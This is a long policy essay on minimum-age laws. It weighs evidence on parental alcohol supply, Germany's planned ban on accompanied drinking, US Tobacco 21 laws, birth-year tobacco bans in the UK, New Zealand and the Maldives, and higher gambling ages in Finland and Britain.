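Even if supply by parents causes harm, it does not follow that the state should forbid it. A ban helps only if it changes what parents do and their children do not drink more with friends instead. These studies compared families under laws that allowed parents to supply alcohol, so they show the risk of the practice but did not test whether a ban would reduce it.

The closest evidence comes from Australia's laws on supplying alcohol to other people's children. *Declining drinking among adolescents*, a review of why teenagers in many countries now drink less, says there is no evidence that these laws drove the fall in Australia. It adds that supply by parents has fallen considerably there over about 15 years, and that the laws may have contributed indirectly. If so, they changed parents' habits even though they mostly did not restrict what parents gave their own children.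 Public advice may have had the same effect while intruding less on family privacy. A ban on parents themselves would be hard to enforce inside the home, as the Doncaster case of 1909 suggested.

The findings weaken one of the main arguments for parental discretion, that parents know their own children best. A mother may know exactly how cautious her son is and still be wrong about what an early drink will do to him, because she cannot learn how alcohol affects teenagers in general by watching one child. This is a good reason to inform her, but it justifies overruling her only if the expected harm is serious enough. One supervised glass of wine would not meet the test of serious harm that American law usually applies to parents' decisions, though regularly giving a 13-year-old enough to get drunk might well.

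Germany's government wants to stop parents from letting young teenagers drink in public, but not in private. In September 2025, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, asked for an end to "accompanied drinking", in which teenagers drink in public with a parent (Bundesrat 2025). It cited a survey in which 63.3% of 14- and 15-year-olds had tried alcohol and about one in twelve had binge drunk in the past month. The survey figures do not show how many of them drank with their parents. The Bundesrat also said that accompanied drinking has a clearly negative influence compared with a consistent ban, but studies of this kind cannot establish that.

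In August 2026 the government included the repeal in a long bill on child welfare services, the *Entwurf eines Ersten Gesetzes zur Strukturreform der Kinder- und Jugendhilfe* (Bundesregierung, 2026). The exception would end the day after the law's publication. A 15-year-old could then no longer drink a beer with her father in a restaurant. n-tv's *Bundesregierung will begleitetes Trinken verbieten* (2026) describes the ban as applying in public places, so he could still give her a beer at home. The German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) welcomed the repeal in its *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Krebsforschungszentrums zum Referentenentwurf eines Ersten Gesetzes zur Strukturreform*. The winegrowers' association (DWV), which wants the general age for wine and beer to stay at 16, also welcomed it. The winegrowers may have reckoned that giving up a few young customers would help them defend that limit.

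Parliament had apparently not passed the repeal by early December 2026. *Strukturreform der Kinder- und Jugendhilfe* (Hausding, 2026) announced a debate for 8 October in the Bundestag, the elected chamber. On 2 December, the government was still telling members what effects the law would have, according to the Bundestag's *Einzelfall-Bedarfsprüfung in der Kinder- und Jugendhilfe* (2026).

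## Raising the tobacco age to 21 and banning sales by birth year, 2005 to 2026

Few parents give their teenage children cigarettes, though many give them alcohol. Young smokers rely more on friends, and in an American high school some of those friends are already 18. From 2005, towns and then states raised the tobacco age to 21, which had been the limit in many states in 1920. This time the reason was that students would no longer have classmates who could buy tobacco legally.

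### Classmates who can buy

*Do State Tobacco 21 Laws Work?* (Bryan, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) sets out the reasoning behind these "Tobacco 21" laws. In surveys from 1995 to 2009, more than three-quarters of smokers aged 16 and 17 got their cigarettes by some means other than buying them in a shop themselves, such as borrowing, stealing or having someone else buy them. Many of the suppliers may have been 18-year-olds at the same school. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, made the same argument about vaping in 2019, saying that 18-year-olds who could buy the devices were sharing them with younger classmates. A 16-year-old would also find it harder to pass for 21 than for 18.

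Supporters were also concerned about the 18-year-olds themselves. About 46% of adult smokers had smoked daily before age 18, and nearly 80% before 21. The Institute of Medicine's 1994 figure for age 18 was much higher, so either people had begun smoking daily later or the surveys measured it differently. On the newer figures, many occasional smokers become addicted at ages 18 to 20.

A ban on selling cigarettes to 18-year-olds can be meant to stop them from passing cigarettes to 15-year-old classmates, or to protect the 18-year-olds themselves from addiction. The second aim is paternalism towards adults, and according to Bryan and colleagues, opponents objected to it on the same grounds as to a drinking age of 21. Some added that a higher drinking age at least protects other people from drunk drivers, and that smoking creates no such danger. Protecting younger classmates therefore supports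 a tobacco age of 21 in much the same way that protecting other road users supports a drinking age of 21.

### Needham and England

Needham, a suburb of Boston, raised its tobacco age to 19 in 2003, to 20 in 2004 and to 21 in April 2005. Researchers compared its high-school students with those in 16 surrounding communities that kept the age at 18. Between 2006 and 2010, the share of students who had smoked in the past month fell from 12.9% to 6.7% in Needham and from 14.8% to 12.0% in the other communities, so the fall was 3.4 percentage points larger in Needham. Drinking fell no faster in Needham than elsewhere, so its teenagers were probably not just becoming more cautious in general.

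Campaigners made Needham their standard example, but it is weak evidence. *What is the Relationship Between Raising the Minimum Legal Sales Age* (Davies, Bogdanovica and colleagues, 2024), a review of 23 studies, put the comparison in its worst category for risk of bias. The surveys began more than a year after the last increase, so they cannot show whether smoking in Needham and its neighbours had been following similar trends beforehand. Needham's advantage also faded after about five years. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the evidence base*, suggest that smoking there may have become too rare to fall much further.

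England provides a far larger test of a lower limit, having raised the age from 16 to 18 in October 2007. *Changes in smoking prevalence in 16-17-year-old versus older adults* (Fidler and West, 2010) used monthly household surveys from a year before the change to about a year and a half after it. Smoking fell by 7.1 percentage points among 16- and 17-year-olds and by 2.4 points among older people. The difference of 4.7 points is large, but it is based on only 1,136 people aged 16 or 17.

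*Long-term evaluation of the rise in legal age-of-sale of cigarettes* (Beard, Brown and colleagues, 2020) followed the same surveys to 2018 and compared 16- and 17-year-olds with people aged 18 to 24, a closer match than the whole adult population. It also adjusted for other policies. England had banned smoking in enclosed public places only three months before it raised the age, and picture warnings appeared on packets a year later.

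The share who had ever been regular smokers fell slightly faster among the 16- and 17-year-olds. The data were inconclusive about any effect on current smoking. Before adjustment, current smoking had fallen by about nine percentage points in both groups, but the proportional fall was larger in the younger group (38% compared with 25%), so even the simple comparison depends on the scale used. The early result from England looks too optimistic, though Beard and colleagues had surveyed only 455 people aged 16 or 17 before the change and could easily have missed a modest effect.

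### From a projection to a federal law

In 2015 the Institute of Medicine estimated the effects of a national tobacco age of 21. Its main conclusion, as reported in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Tobacco 21 Laws to Reduce Underage Access*, was that over time 25% fewer people would start smoking at 15 to 17 and 15% fewer at 18 to 20. The effect would be larger among the younger group, who were already barred from buying tobacco, because they would lose their older suppliers. The institute expected adult smoking to fall eventually by 12% and predicted about 223,000 fewer premature deaths among people born between 2000 and 2019.

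These numbers were forecasts, and almost nobody had yet measured what such a law did, but they were influential. About 30 localities had adopted an age of 21 before 2015. By December 2019, when Congress made it the national limit, more than 500 localities and 19 states had done so. The tobacco companies, which had once resisted an age of 21, now supported it. Bryan and colleagues suggest that the companies may have hoped to avoid regulation of flavoured products, which the federal law did not address.

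The state laws differed considerably. According to Marynak and colleagues, some exempted members of the armed forces, and some stopped towns from passing their own rules or penalised young people who bought or possessed tobacco. Others let anyone who was already 18 keep buying it. The federal law needed a further rule from the FDA before the agency could fully enforce it, and nearly three years later the FDA had not issued one.

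The national limit also left researchers without any states that had a lower age limit to use for comparison, so the best studies use data from before 2020.

### Fewer reported smokers at 18 to 20

Friedman and Wu studied local tobacco-21 laws in American metropolitan areas from 2011 to 2016. Evidence for Action's *Do Local Tobacco-21 Laws Reduce Smoking Among 18 to 20 Year-Olds?* reports that the average 18-to-20-year-old exposed to these laws became 1.2 percentage points less likely to be an established smoker. A city's law covers only part of its metropolitan area, so young people can buy tobacco in the next town. For a fully covered area, the estimated reduction is 3.1 points.

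Bryan and colleagues studied statewide laws, which are harder to evade. Using difference-in-differences on a large telephone survey from 2009 to 2019, they found that the laws reduced smoking among people aged 18 to 20 by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points. Smoking did not fall comparably among people aged 21 and over, whom the laws did not restrict, which makes a general decline in smoking in those states a less likely explanation. The effect was larger among 18-year-olds than among 19- and 20-year-olds, and larger among those who had dropped out of high school.

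Abouk, De and Pesko (2024), in *Estimating the Effects of Tobacco-21 on Youth Tobacco Use and Sales*, used a school survey and counted both local and state laws. Smoking in the twelfth grade, where most pupils are 17 or 18, fell by 2.1 percentage points, about a fifth of its earlier level. Local laws alone reduced it by only 1.1 points. The fall was mostly among pupils who had smoked once or twice, and regular smoking did not change. DiFranza, by contrast, had found that when states enforced the age of 18, fewer pupils smoked daily but no fewer had ever tried tobacco.

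Cotti, DeCicca and Nesson (2024), in *The Effects of Tobacco 21 Laws on Smoking and Vaping*, used a survey that followed the same people year after year. They found a fall of 1.9 points at ages 18 to 20, or 2.6 points when they also subtracted the change among people aged 21 to 25 in the same states.

Here are the main estimates on one scale:

| Study | Group and laws | Change in smokers per 1,000 people |
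|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Wu | Ages 18 to 20, local laws | 12 fewer on average; 31 fewer with full coverage |
| Bryan and colleagues | Ages 18 to 20, state laws | 25 to 39 fewer |
| Abouk and colleagues | Twelfth grade, local and state laws | 21 fewer |
| Cotti and colleagues | Ages 18 to 20, state laws | 19 to 26 fewer |
| Li and colleagues | Ages 11 to 20, four studies combined | 10 fewer |

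Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in whom they counted. School surveys miss dropouts, who seem to respond most to the law. Local laws do less than state laws because a young smoker can drive to a place the law doesn't cover. The way studies report their results also makes them sound further apart than they are. Abouk and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of a 39% fall, but it compared only young people who had already tried smoking or vaping, and a large percentage fall from a low rate may be only a few percentage points.

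The combined estimate by Li and colleagues is the lowest partly because it includes children as young as 11, few of whom smoke anyway. It updates an earlier meta-analysis with searches up to October 2025. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 30 fewer smokers per 1,000 to 3 more, so the average effect is not statistically significant. Li and colleagues also calculated that the true effect in a new place would probably lie between 50 fewer and 20 more smokers per 1,000, so a legislature that adopts the age of 21 cannot assume it will get the average result.

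Davies and colleagues could not combine the results of the 23 studies they reviewed because the methods were too different. Of the 34 estimates in those studies, 16 favoured the higher age, one favoured the lower age, 14 were not significant and three had no significance test. Studies that covered many laws found a significant fall in smoking in 71% of their analyses, compared with 18% for studies of a single law. Other local changes can easily distort the results of a study of one city or state, and its sample may be too small to detect a change of two percentage points. Davies and colleagues rated the evidence of less smoking among 18- to 20-year-olds as moderate quality. All of it comes from the United States, although several other countries, including Japan, Thailand and Singapore, reportedly have a tobacco age of at least 20.

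### Smokers who stop admitting it

Nearly all these results depend on young people telling the truth about smoking, and a new law may make them less willing to do so. If an 18-year-old reports smoking when he can buy cigarettes legally, but hides it after the legal age rises to 21, the survey will show one fewer smoker even though he still smokes.

Cotti and colleagues could check this because some people in their survey also gave urine samples. They measured NNAL, which the body makes from a chemical found in tobacco but not in meaningful amounts in vapes. NNAL stays in the body for weeks, so measuring it detects smokers even if they have not had a cigarette that day. They also measured cotinine, which the body makes from any nicotine. If the laws had cut smoking as much as the interviews suggested, NNAL should have fallen clearly. It hardly changed, although cotinine fell in some comparisons.

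Among people whose levels of NNAL, a marker of tobacco exposure, were so high that they were almost certainly smokers, the probability that an 18- to 20-year-old admitted to smoking fell by 70 to 74 percentage points after a state raised the age to 21.

The 70% figure cannot be right for young smokers in general, and Cotti and colleagues warn that the sample was very small. About 190 in every 1,000 people of this age in the survey smoked. If 70% of them had started to deny it, reported smoking would have fallen by around 13 percentage points, but it fell by about two. A much smaller change in honesty would still distort the results. If only one smoker in ten began to lie, reported smoking would fall by 19 per 1,000 people, which is as large as the lower of the two estimates Cotti and colleagues obtained from interviews.

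Sales figures avoid this problem but have others. Abouk and colleagues found that cigarette sales fell by 7.1% in places that raised the age, and by 12.4% where the population was youngest. These falls look too big. People aged 18 to 20 are only about 5% of American adults, so total sales would be unlikely to fall by 7% even if they all stopped smoking. The data also cover only 2% of purchases at convenience stores, and some customers may have switched shops.

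Smokers' own reports of how they got cigarettes are better evidence that the laws had some effect. Among smokers aged 18 to 20 in the survey used by Cotti and colleagues, the share who bought their own cigarettes fell by about 33 percentage points, from 89%. Some of those who still bought their own went to another state. In the school survey, pupils aged 18 and over who tried to buy cigarettes were nearly 19 percentage points more likely to leave without them, so shops were clearly refusing more of these customers.

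Cotti and colleagues also followed people who had lived under the higher age and then turned 21. Those who had used neither cigarettes nor vapes when the survey began were about three percentage points less likely to smoke afterwards than similar people in other states. This suggests that the law prevents some people from ever starting, rather than just delaying them. These respondents also had less reason to lie about smoking, because they could buy tobacco legally at 21. The laws probably did reduce smoking among 18- to 20-year-olds, but by somewhat less than the surveys indicate.

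### Whether the younger pupils smoke less

If the argument about classmates is right, smoking should also fall among people under 18. Bryan and colleagues found a fall among 16- and 17-year-olds, while Cotti and colleagues found no change at ages 12 to 17. Abouk and colleagues found a fall of 0.7 percentage points among eighth-graders, but they advise against relying on their results for younger pupils, because trends in use already differed between places with and without the laws before the laws took effect.

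The two largest studies reviewed by Davies and colleagues found little or no fall in smoking after the age rose to 21. Each covered more than two million pupils in the seventh, ninth and eleventh grades of a single state. The odds that a pupil smoked were 0.98 times as high in one study and 0.99 times in the other, and the confidence intervals exclude falls of more than 6% and 3% respectively. The only estimate in the review that was significantly unfavourable to the higher age also concerned high-school pupils, in New York City. Davies and colleagues rated the evidence for ages 11 to 17 as low in quality, partly because the results conflict.

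None of this directly refutes the Institute of Medicine, which was predicting how many people would start smoking over many years. But if losing 18-year-old suppliers mattered as much as the institute thought, some of the effect should have appeared within a few years. Pupils who could no longer get cigarettes from classmates may have turned to older brothers or colleagues at work, or 18-year-olds may have kept getting cigarettes and sharing them.

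The evidence is therefore stronger for the young adults whom the law restricts than for the minors it is meant to protect. As a result, the case for a minimum age of 21 depends on paternalism more than its supporters usually admitted.

Cotti and colleagues describe a study by Friedman and Pesko in which the laws did less to reduce smoking where states also penalised young people for buying, using or possessing tobacco. The randomised trial in 24 towns suggested instead that such penalties help. The trial has the stronger design, but it tested active enforcement against minors, and states may not enforce the penalties in their laws.

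### Switching to and from vaping

When the campaign to raise the tobacco age to 21 began, vaping barely existed. By 2019 nearly 28% of American high-school pupils said they had vaped in the past month. Age limits on vapes may lead teenagers who cannot buy them to smoke instead, which is worse for them. Abouk and colleagues cite five studies that found these limits increased smoking and one that found the opposite.

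Tobacco 21 laws cover both cigarettes and e-cigarettes, so a young buyer gains nothing by switching. Vaping seems to have fallen along with smoking. Among twelfth graders it dropped by 7.7 percentage points, more than half its earlier level. Bryan and colleagues found a fall of 6 to 12 points among 18-year-olds still at school, though more of those who vaped now borrowed the device from someone else. They also found less marijuana use and some reduction in drinking, so young people do not seem to have replaced tobacco with either. Cotti and colleagues, however, found no significant change in vaping overall. Among people who already smoked or vaped when the survey began, they found an increase in vaping with one method but not with the other.

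Abouk and colleagues found that raising the age to 21 for both cigarettes and vapes made pupils more worried about vaping but had less effect on their views of cigarettes. Experts in one survey put the risk of vaping at about a third of that of smoking. If a law leads smokers to think the two are equally dangerous, fewer will switch to vapes. Abouk and colleagues suggest that an age limit of 21 for cigarettes alone might do more for public health. Whether it would depends on how many teenagers would start vaping who would otherwise have used neither product.

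### Sales bans by birth year

When some American states raised the tobacco age to 21, they let people who could already buy tobacco continue to do so. For a few years, the right to buy therefore depended on whether a person was born before or after a certain date. This distinction ended once all the exempted buyers had turned 21. A birth-year ban makes such a distinction permanent.

New Zealand's parliament passed the first national law banning tobacco sales by birth year in December 2022. It would have banned the sale of smoked tobacco to anyone born from 2009 onwards, while leaving vapes on sale to adults. A new coalition government repealed the ban in February 2024, before it took effect, arguing that it would feed a black market. The same repeal removed plans to cut the nicotine in cigarettes and close most tobacco outlets, so the government was not rejecting the birth-year ban alone.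 Because the ban never took effect, its repeal is not evidence of whether it would have worked.

The Maldives put a birth-year ban into force in November 2025. It forbids people born from 2007 onwards to buy or use tobacco, so it is also a possession ban.

In Britain, a Conservative government proposed a birth-year ban but lost office before Parliament passed it, and the Labour government took it up. The Tobacco and Vapes Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. From 1 January 2027, no shop in the United Kingdom may ever sell tobacco, cigarette papers or herbal cigarettes to people born after 2008, according to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024). Vapes remain legal for adults because the government regards them as less harmful than smoking and useful for quitting.

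The ban changes almost nothing on its first day, because the oldest people it covers turn 18 that day and shops already had to refuse anyone younger. After that, the effective minimum age rises by one year every year, reaching 21 in 2030 and 41 in 2050.

The Act punishes sellers and does not make smoking a crime. But the Department of Health and Social Care's *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers* (2026) says that adults will also commit an offence if they buy tobacco for someone born after the cut-off. In 2045, a 40-year-old woman will be allowed to buy cigarettes for herself but not for her 35-year-old husband. Shopkeepers may find the rule easier than an ordinary age limit because they only need to check whether a customer was born before 2009, without working out the customer's age.

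### A dispute about adults

Parental authority plays little part in this argument because it ends at 18. A birth-year ban starts by protecting children, but as they age it restricts people of 30 and 50, whom Mill's exception for the young does not cover.

Supporters reply that people usually decide to smoke before they are adults. The NHS says that around 83% of smokers start in their teens. Many are addicted by the time they are old enough to judge the risk, and about three-quarters of smokers in England say they would not start if they could choose again. On this view, the law restricts adults very little, because few 30-year-olds who have never smoked want to start, and anyone who could legally buy cigarettes before the ban still can.

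If hardly anyone starts smoking as an adult, as this reply claims, an age limit that kept teenagers away from cigarettes would be enough, and there would be no need to refuse a man of 40. Supporters therefore have to argue that ordinary age limits fail because older friends supply the young. A birth-year ban would gradually deal with that. In 2035 a sixteen-year-old's brother of 25 will be unable to buy cigarettes legally, and some years later the same will be true of most teenagers' parents. This argument extends the one about classmates and is not paternalist. But it has the same weakness, because studies have not shown convincingly that removing 18- to 20-year-old suppliers reduces smoking among under-18s. A ban that removes nearly all the suppliers might do better, but nobody has yet been able to test it.

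The ban can also be defended as a restriction on adults for their own good, on the grounds that nicotine is addictive. Mill himself thought the law should not enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery, because freedom cannot require that someone be "free not to be free". Nicotine arguably takes away freedom in a similar way. The comparison is strained, because millions of people have given up smoking, whereas slaves were not free to leave. It still has some force for a product that most users regret using and that, according to the NHS, kills around 75,000 people a year in the United Kingdom.

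Opponents also object to the unequal treatment. An ordinary age limit only makes people wait. Under the new law, a person born on 31 December 2008 may buy cigarettes for the rest of his life, and one born the next day never may. When both are 41, no difference in maturity could justify serving only one of them. Malaysia's government dropped a similar proposal in 2023 after legal advice that it might violate the constitution's guarantee of equality. Supporters can answer that banning cigarettes for everyone, the obvious way to treat people equally, would force existing smokers to quit or buy illegally. A birth-date cutoff avoids this for people who are already addicted. That is a good reason to draw a line somewhere, though people born just after the cutoff will find it less convincing.

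The remaining objection is that people can evade a birth-year ban. Young Americans evaded the minimum age of 21 by getting others to buy for them and by crossing state lines. As a birth-year ban covers more adults, illegal sellers will have more potential customers with their own money. But each new group should contain fewer people who already smoke and want to buy. Which effect is larger will depend largely on whether the ban keeps the first few groups from starting to smoke.

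## Raising the gambling age and the dispute over loot boxes, 2010 to 2026

Governments tax tobacco and alcohol, but they often sell gambling themselves. In Finland a state-owned company, Veikkaus, runs nearly all legal gambling. Raisamo, Kinnunen and colleagues write in *Adolescent Gambling, Gambling Expenditure and Gambling–Related Harms in Finland, 2011–2017* (2019) that its profits paid for culture, science, sport and youth work, and that about half of those profits came from the top 5% of gamblers. Since 2024 the money has gone into the general state budget, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Gambling legislation helps to prevent and reduce gambling-related harm*. Britain licenses a company to run its National Lottery, and ministers must by law maximise the money it raises for good causes, as long as players are protected.

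This gives the state a conflict of interest, because it loses income if it raises the gambling age or makes shops enforce the limit. Mill distrusted dealers who profit from drunkenness, and a government that profits from gambling losses deserves some of the same suspicion.

Gambling laws also made more exceptions for the young than tobacco laws did. Finns could play slot machines from the age of 15, Britons could buy lottery tickets at 16, and British children of any age may still play crane grab machines. One reason is that the harm from gambling is harder to see than the physical damage from tobacco. A young gambler may lose money, lie about it, quarrel with his parents or be unable to stop, and researchers mostly have to ask people whether these things have happened to them.

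### Finland takes children off the slot machines

Finland has unusually many slot machines in everyday places such as supermarkets, kiosks, petrol stations and cafés, where children passed them all the time. The country raised its age limit from 15 to 18 for most gambling in October 2010 and for slot machines in July 2011. In *Only adults can play slot machines*, the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health argued that young people are more prone to problem gambling and that those who start early are more likely to develop it later. It added that minors could no longer play even with an adult beside them, so the change also took a decision away from parents.

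The share of 12- to 16-year-olds who had played slot machines in the past six months fell from 44% in 2011 to 13% in 2013, according to an earlier study cited in *Gambling Among Finnish 14–16-Year-Old Adolescents* (Latvala, Lintonen and colleagues, 2021). The 2021 paper itself used a much larger school survey, with more than 430,000 answers from pupils aged 14 to 16. In that survey, the share of boys who gambled weekly in any form was 39% in 2008–09, 36% in 2010–11 and 11% in 2013, then rose slightly to 13% in 2017. Among girls it fell from 5% to about 1%.

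A before-and-after comparison cannot show what would have happened without the law. Youth gambling also fell in Britain and Minnesota, where the age limit had not changed, and Finnish teenagers were drinking and smoking less too. They may have preferred to spend time on their phones. The same reform restricted advertising to young people, so the age limit was not the only change. Some pupils may also have stopped admitting that they gambled once it was illegal, as some young American smokers seem to have done with smoking.

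Two further pieces of evidence make it unlikely that a general trend caused most of the fall. First, *Nuorten päihteiden käyttö ja rahapelaaminen* (Raitasalo, 2024) reports a longer series of surveys of 15- and 16-year-olds, starting in 1995. Between 36% and 45% of boys played slot machines every week in each of the five surveys up to 2011, with no sign of a decline. In the next survey, in 2015, the figure was 9%. Second, the declines abroad were much more gradual. In England and Wales, for example, the share of 11- to 15-year-olds who had gambled in the past week fell from 22% to 16% over nine years.

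The second is a comparison group. Raisamo and colleagues surveyed 18-year-olds, who could gamble legally throughout, as well as 12- to 16-year-olds. Between 2011 and 2017 the share who had gambled in the past six months fell from 42.0% to 14.6% in the younger group and from 51.5% to 50.2% among the 18-year-olds. A simple difference-in-differences calculation gives

(14.6 − 42.0) − (50.2 − 51.5) = −26.1 percentage points.

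The true effect may be smaller. The paper's age-standardised figures show falls of 22 points among underage boys and 15 among underage girls, and a new fashion for online games might have drawn younger teenagers away from gambling first. The change is still far larger than any study found after American states raised the tobacco age to 21.

The difference may lie partly in the product. Children cannot pass a slot machine around among classmates as they can cigarettes, and they have to play it in public. That would help explain why the limit worked despite poor supervision. Latvala and colleagues cite a test-purchase study which found that shops and other premises enforced the gambling age weakly. Those premises receive a share of the machines' revenue, so they earned money when they let children play.

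### Problem gambling and the children who kept playing

As fewer children gambled, fewer also seem to have been harmed by it. Raisamo and colleagues asked gamblers about eight harms, including guilt, quarrels with parents, missed school and stealing money to gamble. Among gamblers aged 12 to 16, the share reporting at least one fell from 13.5% in 2011 to 7.4% in 2017. Since there were also far fewer gamblers, the share of all 12- to 16-year-olds who reported harm must have fallen from roughly 6% to 1%.

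It is less clear whether the limit protects people once they turn 18. In *Raising the legal gambling age in Finland*, Nordmyr and Österman (2016) compared past-year gamblers in 2011 with those in 2014. Problem gambling fell from 16.3% to 3.4% among those aged 18 and 19, and did not change significantly among those aged 20 and 21. It also fell from 8.0% to zero among 15- to 17-year-olds, but the zero mostly reflects a small sample. Nordmyr and Österman advise caution.

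Raisamo and colleagues found no such improvement at 18. The share of 18-year-old gamblers reporting harm was 11.5% in 2011 and 11.1% in 2017, though fewer reported more than one kind of harm. The 18-year-olds of 2017 were about 12 when the law changed, yet half of them had gambled in the past six months, the same share as before. The limit seems to have delayed gambling for several years without making people less likely to take it up. A delay is still useful if gambling harms younger players more, but the ministry had hoped for more when it said that habits formed young last a lifetime.

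The benefits were also unequal. Latvala and colleagues divided pupils by their parents' education and by whether a parent had been out of work in the past year. These are the shares who gambled every week in the two groups furthest apart:

| Pupils | 2008–09 | 2013–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Boys with highly educated, employed parents | 37.6% | 10.6% |
| Boys with little-educated parents and unemployment in the family | 50.4% | 34.4% |
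| Girls with highly educated, employed parents | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| Girls with little-educated parents and unemployment in the family | 13.4% | 8.2% |

Among boys, the gap nearly doubled, from 13 to 24 percentage points. Among girls, the gap in percentage points narrowed a little, but the disadvantaged girls went from being three or four times as likely to gamble every week to about ten times as likely. Weekly gambling fell in every group, but the law helped poorer children much less.

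Latvala and colleagues suggest that educated parents may take gambling more seriously and supervise their children more closely, and that parents who gamble more may set an example for their children. Their survey did not ask about either. If they are right, the limit worked partly by giving parents a rule to enforce, and it was weakest where parents did not enforce it. That would be a problem for leaving the decision to parents, because the children who would depend most on protection at home have the least of it.

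### The 2024 figures and the question of substitution

Raitasalo reports that by 2024, 25% of boys and 6% of girls aged 15 and 16 played slot machines, down from 87% and 54% in 2011. Only 4% of boys played every week. In Macedo (2024), *Underage gambling in Finland still prevalent despite minimum age increase in 2011*, the Finnish gambling lawyer Antti Koivula argues that the official summary should have led with the quarter of boys who still gamble, which he calls "way too much for my liking".

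The latest part of the decline probably has causes other than the age limit. Since January 2021 players have had to identify themselves before using most machines, so enforcement on those machines does not depend on a cashier noticing a child. The number of machines outside gambling halls also roughly halved between 2019 and 2022. In addition, the survey moved from paper to computer in 2024, and the share of sampled pupils who took part fell from 89% to 66%, so the figures are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

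Children who stopped playing slot machines may have switched to other gambling, perhaps online games. In Raitasalo's figures, the share of children who gambled in any form rose from 20% in 2015 to 34% in 2019, while slot-machine play was falling, and then dropped to 15% in 2024. But the 2015 figure may come from a different question, since the report dates the general question about gambling to 2019.

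The best Finnish evidence on substitution concerns adults. Buri, Karjalainen and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of limiting access to gambling*, used Veikkaus's records of identified players to study the closure of gambling machines in shops and bars in 2022 and 2023. They compared people who had played at those places with people who had played only at others. Players moved about two-thirds of the money they had been staking on a closed machine to other machines. Their total gambling still fell by 5.9%, and on average they did not switch significantly to other games. The 20% who gambled most did switch somewhat to other games, but they also gambled less overall.

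During the pandemic, Buri and colleagues also compared Central Finland, which closed its machines for months, with neighbouring North Savo, which kept them open. The closures cut gambling by around 40%, without a significant shift to online gambling, and the effect disappeared once the machines reopened. The data did not include bets on foreign websites, which account for about half of Finnish online gambling, but searches for online casinos did not rise more in one region than in the other.

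Unlike these closures, an age limit shuts teenagers out of every machine at once. If players mostly replace one machine with another, a limit on all of them should lead to less substitution than closing a few. Teenagers may be quicker than adults to switch to gambling on their phones, though, and we cannot tell from the study whether they did.

### Britain raises the lottery age as a precaution

When Britain launched its National Lottery in 1994, it set the minimum age at 16 because it saw a weekly draw as a small bet for good causes, unlike casino gambling. Scratchcards followed in 1995 and online instant-win games in 2003. Players of both learn the result at once and can play again immediately, which makes it easier to chase losses.

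In 2019 the government set out three options for the National Lottery's minimum age: keep it at 16, raise it to 18 for instant-win games only, or raise it to 18 for all games. It leaned towards the second. The department responsible for culture and sport (DCMS) estimated in its *Consultation on the minimum age for playing National Lottery games* (2019) that 16- and 17-year-olds had spent £47 million on the lottery in 2017/18. Scratchcards made up 68% of this, draws 32% and online instant-win games less than 1%.

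The department had little evidence of harm. In a health survey, 1.0% of people who played the draws and 1.8% of those who bought scratchcards were problem gamblers, compared with 2.5% to 13.7% for other kinds of gambling. Those figures covered everyone aged 16 and over, and many of the problem gamblers also played other games. Among people who took part in only one activity, the rate was 0.2%.

Two studies found that adults who recalled playing scratchcards at 16 or 17 were more likely to have gambling problems. But someone drawn to gambling at 16 might have developed a problem anyway, and people with a problem may remember their early bets better. Interviews gave a more worrying picture of a few teenagers, who kept their play secret or saw the lottery as a way to "progress their lives".

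The government chose the third option, which took effect in October 2021. In its *Government response to the consultation on the minimum age* (2020), the UK government acknowledged that it had no compelling evidence that playing at 16 caused harm and called the decision precautionary. It also cited public opinion, three parliamentary inquiries and the practice of other countries, since only four of about 50 jurisdictions allowed lottery play at 16. The 2019 assessment had found no country whose change in lottery age could serve as a test, though it seems to have overlooked Finland.

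A precaution of this kind is easiest to defend when the possible harm is serious and the restriction imposes little burden. Here the financial costs were small. DCMS's *Increasing the minimum age of sale for National Lottery games to 18* (2020) estimated that good causes would lose about £6 million a year out of £1.8 billion, and that the lottery company and shops would face one-off costs of between £10 million and £18 million. A 17-year-old who has to wait a year for a scratchcard also loses very little. The same reasoning would be much weaker for a product that teenagers use to learn or to talk to one another, because a mistaken ban would deprive them of something important.

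Even so, the precautionary argument does not explain the government's choice. The limited evidence mainly concerned scratchcards, and the second option would have dealt with those by raising the age for them but not for the weekly draw. The government dropped it because the lottery company and retailers said two ages would confuse staff and customers. Sixteen-year-olds therefore lost access to the weekly draw largely for the convenience of shops. Retailers were divided. In a survey of 1,174 independent shops, 38% wanted to keep the age at 16, 34% wanted 18 for everything and only 4% wanted the split.

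Other, more practical objections were that few 16- and 17-year-olds played and that shops already obeyed the existing limit. One trade body predicted that adults would buy tickets for those now too young to buy their own, and a lottery operator feared that the change would lead to tighter rules for lotteries generally. Finland and Britain both raised the age limit despite their income from gambling, which counts against the suspicion that a state will always protect its revenue. But British 16- and 17-year-olds provided only 0.4% of the money for good causes, so Britain's decision shows little about what a government would do if it stood to lose a large part of its income.

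### What British surveys have found since

The youth surveys since 2021 cannot measure the effect of the change, because most of the pupils, aged 11 to 17, were too young to buy a ticket even under the old limit, and the comparable series starts only in 2022. *Fewer British Teenagers Are Gambling With Their Own Money, UKGC Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 26% had spent their own money on gambling in the past year, down from 31% in 2022. Most of that fall came in a single year, and Lottery Daily's *UKGC study highlights family exposure impacts on Youth gambling* (2024) attributes it partly to differences between the samples. Public Health Wales' *More than one in five year 11 boys in Wales report gambling* (2026) found a significant increase in gambling among boys aged 15 and 16. The industry also distrusts the national survey, and Bjoerck's *Fact or fantasy?* (2026) reports that analysts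 think some of its numbers are not credible.

The surveys are more informative about how minors get round the limit. In the Gambling Commission's *Young People and Gambling 2025* (2025), 7% of pupils had played scratchcards in the past year. Of these, 94% said that someone else had bought the last card for them, up from 89% a year earlier. Only 4%, or about three in every thousand of all pupils, had bought it themselves in a shop. Shops seem to be enforcing the limit, but the trade body was right that adults can buy the cards for minors, which in this respect makes scratchcards more like cigarettes than slot machines.

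Many of these adults are probably parents. The Gambling Commission also found that 57% of young people who gambled had done so with a parent or guardian, and 15% had done so alone. Some had used a parent's account to bet or visit gambling websites, 31% with permission and 7% without. Those percentages must refer to a small group, because only 8% of all pupils had gambled online. They still suggest that children who use a parent's account to gamble more often have permission than not, and an age check at registration cannot prevent either.

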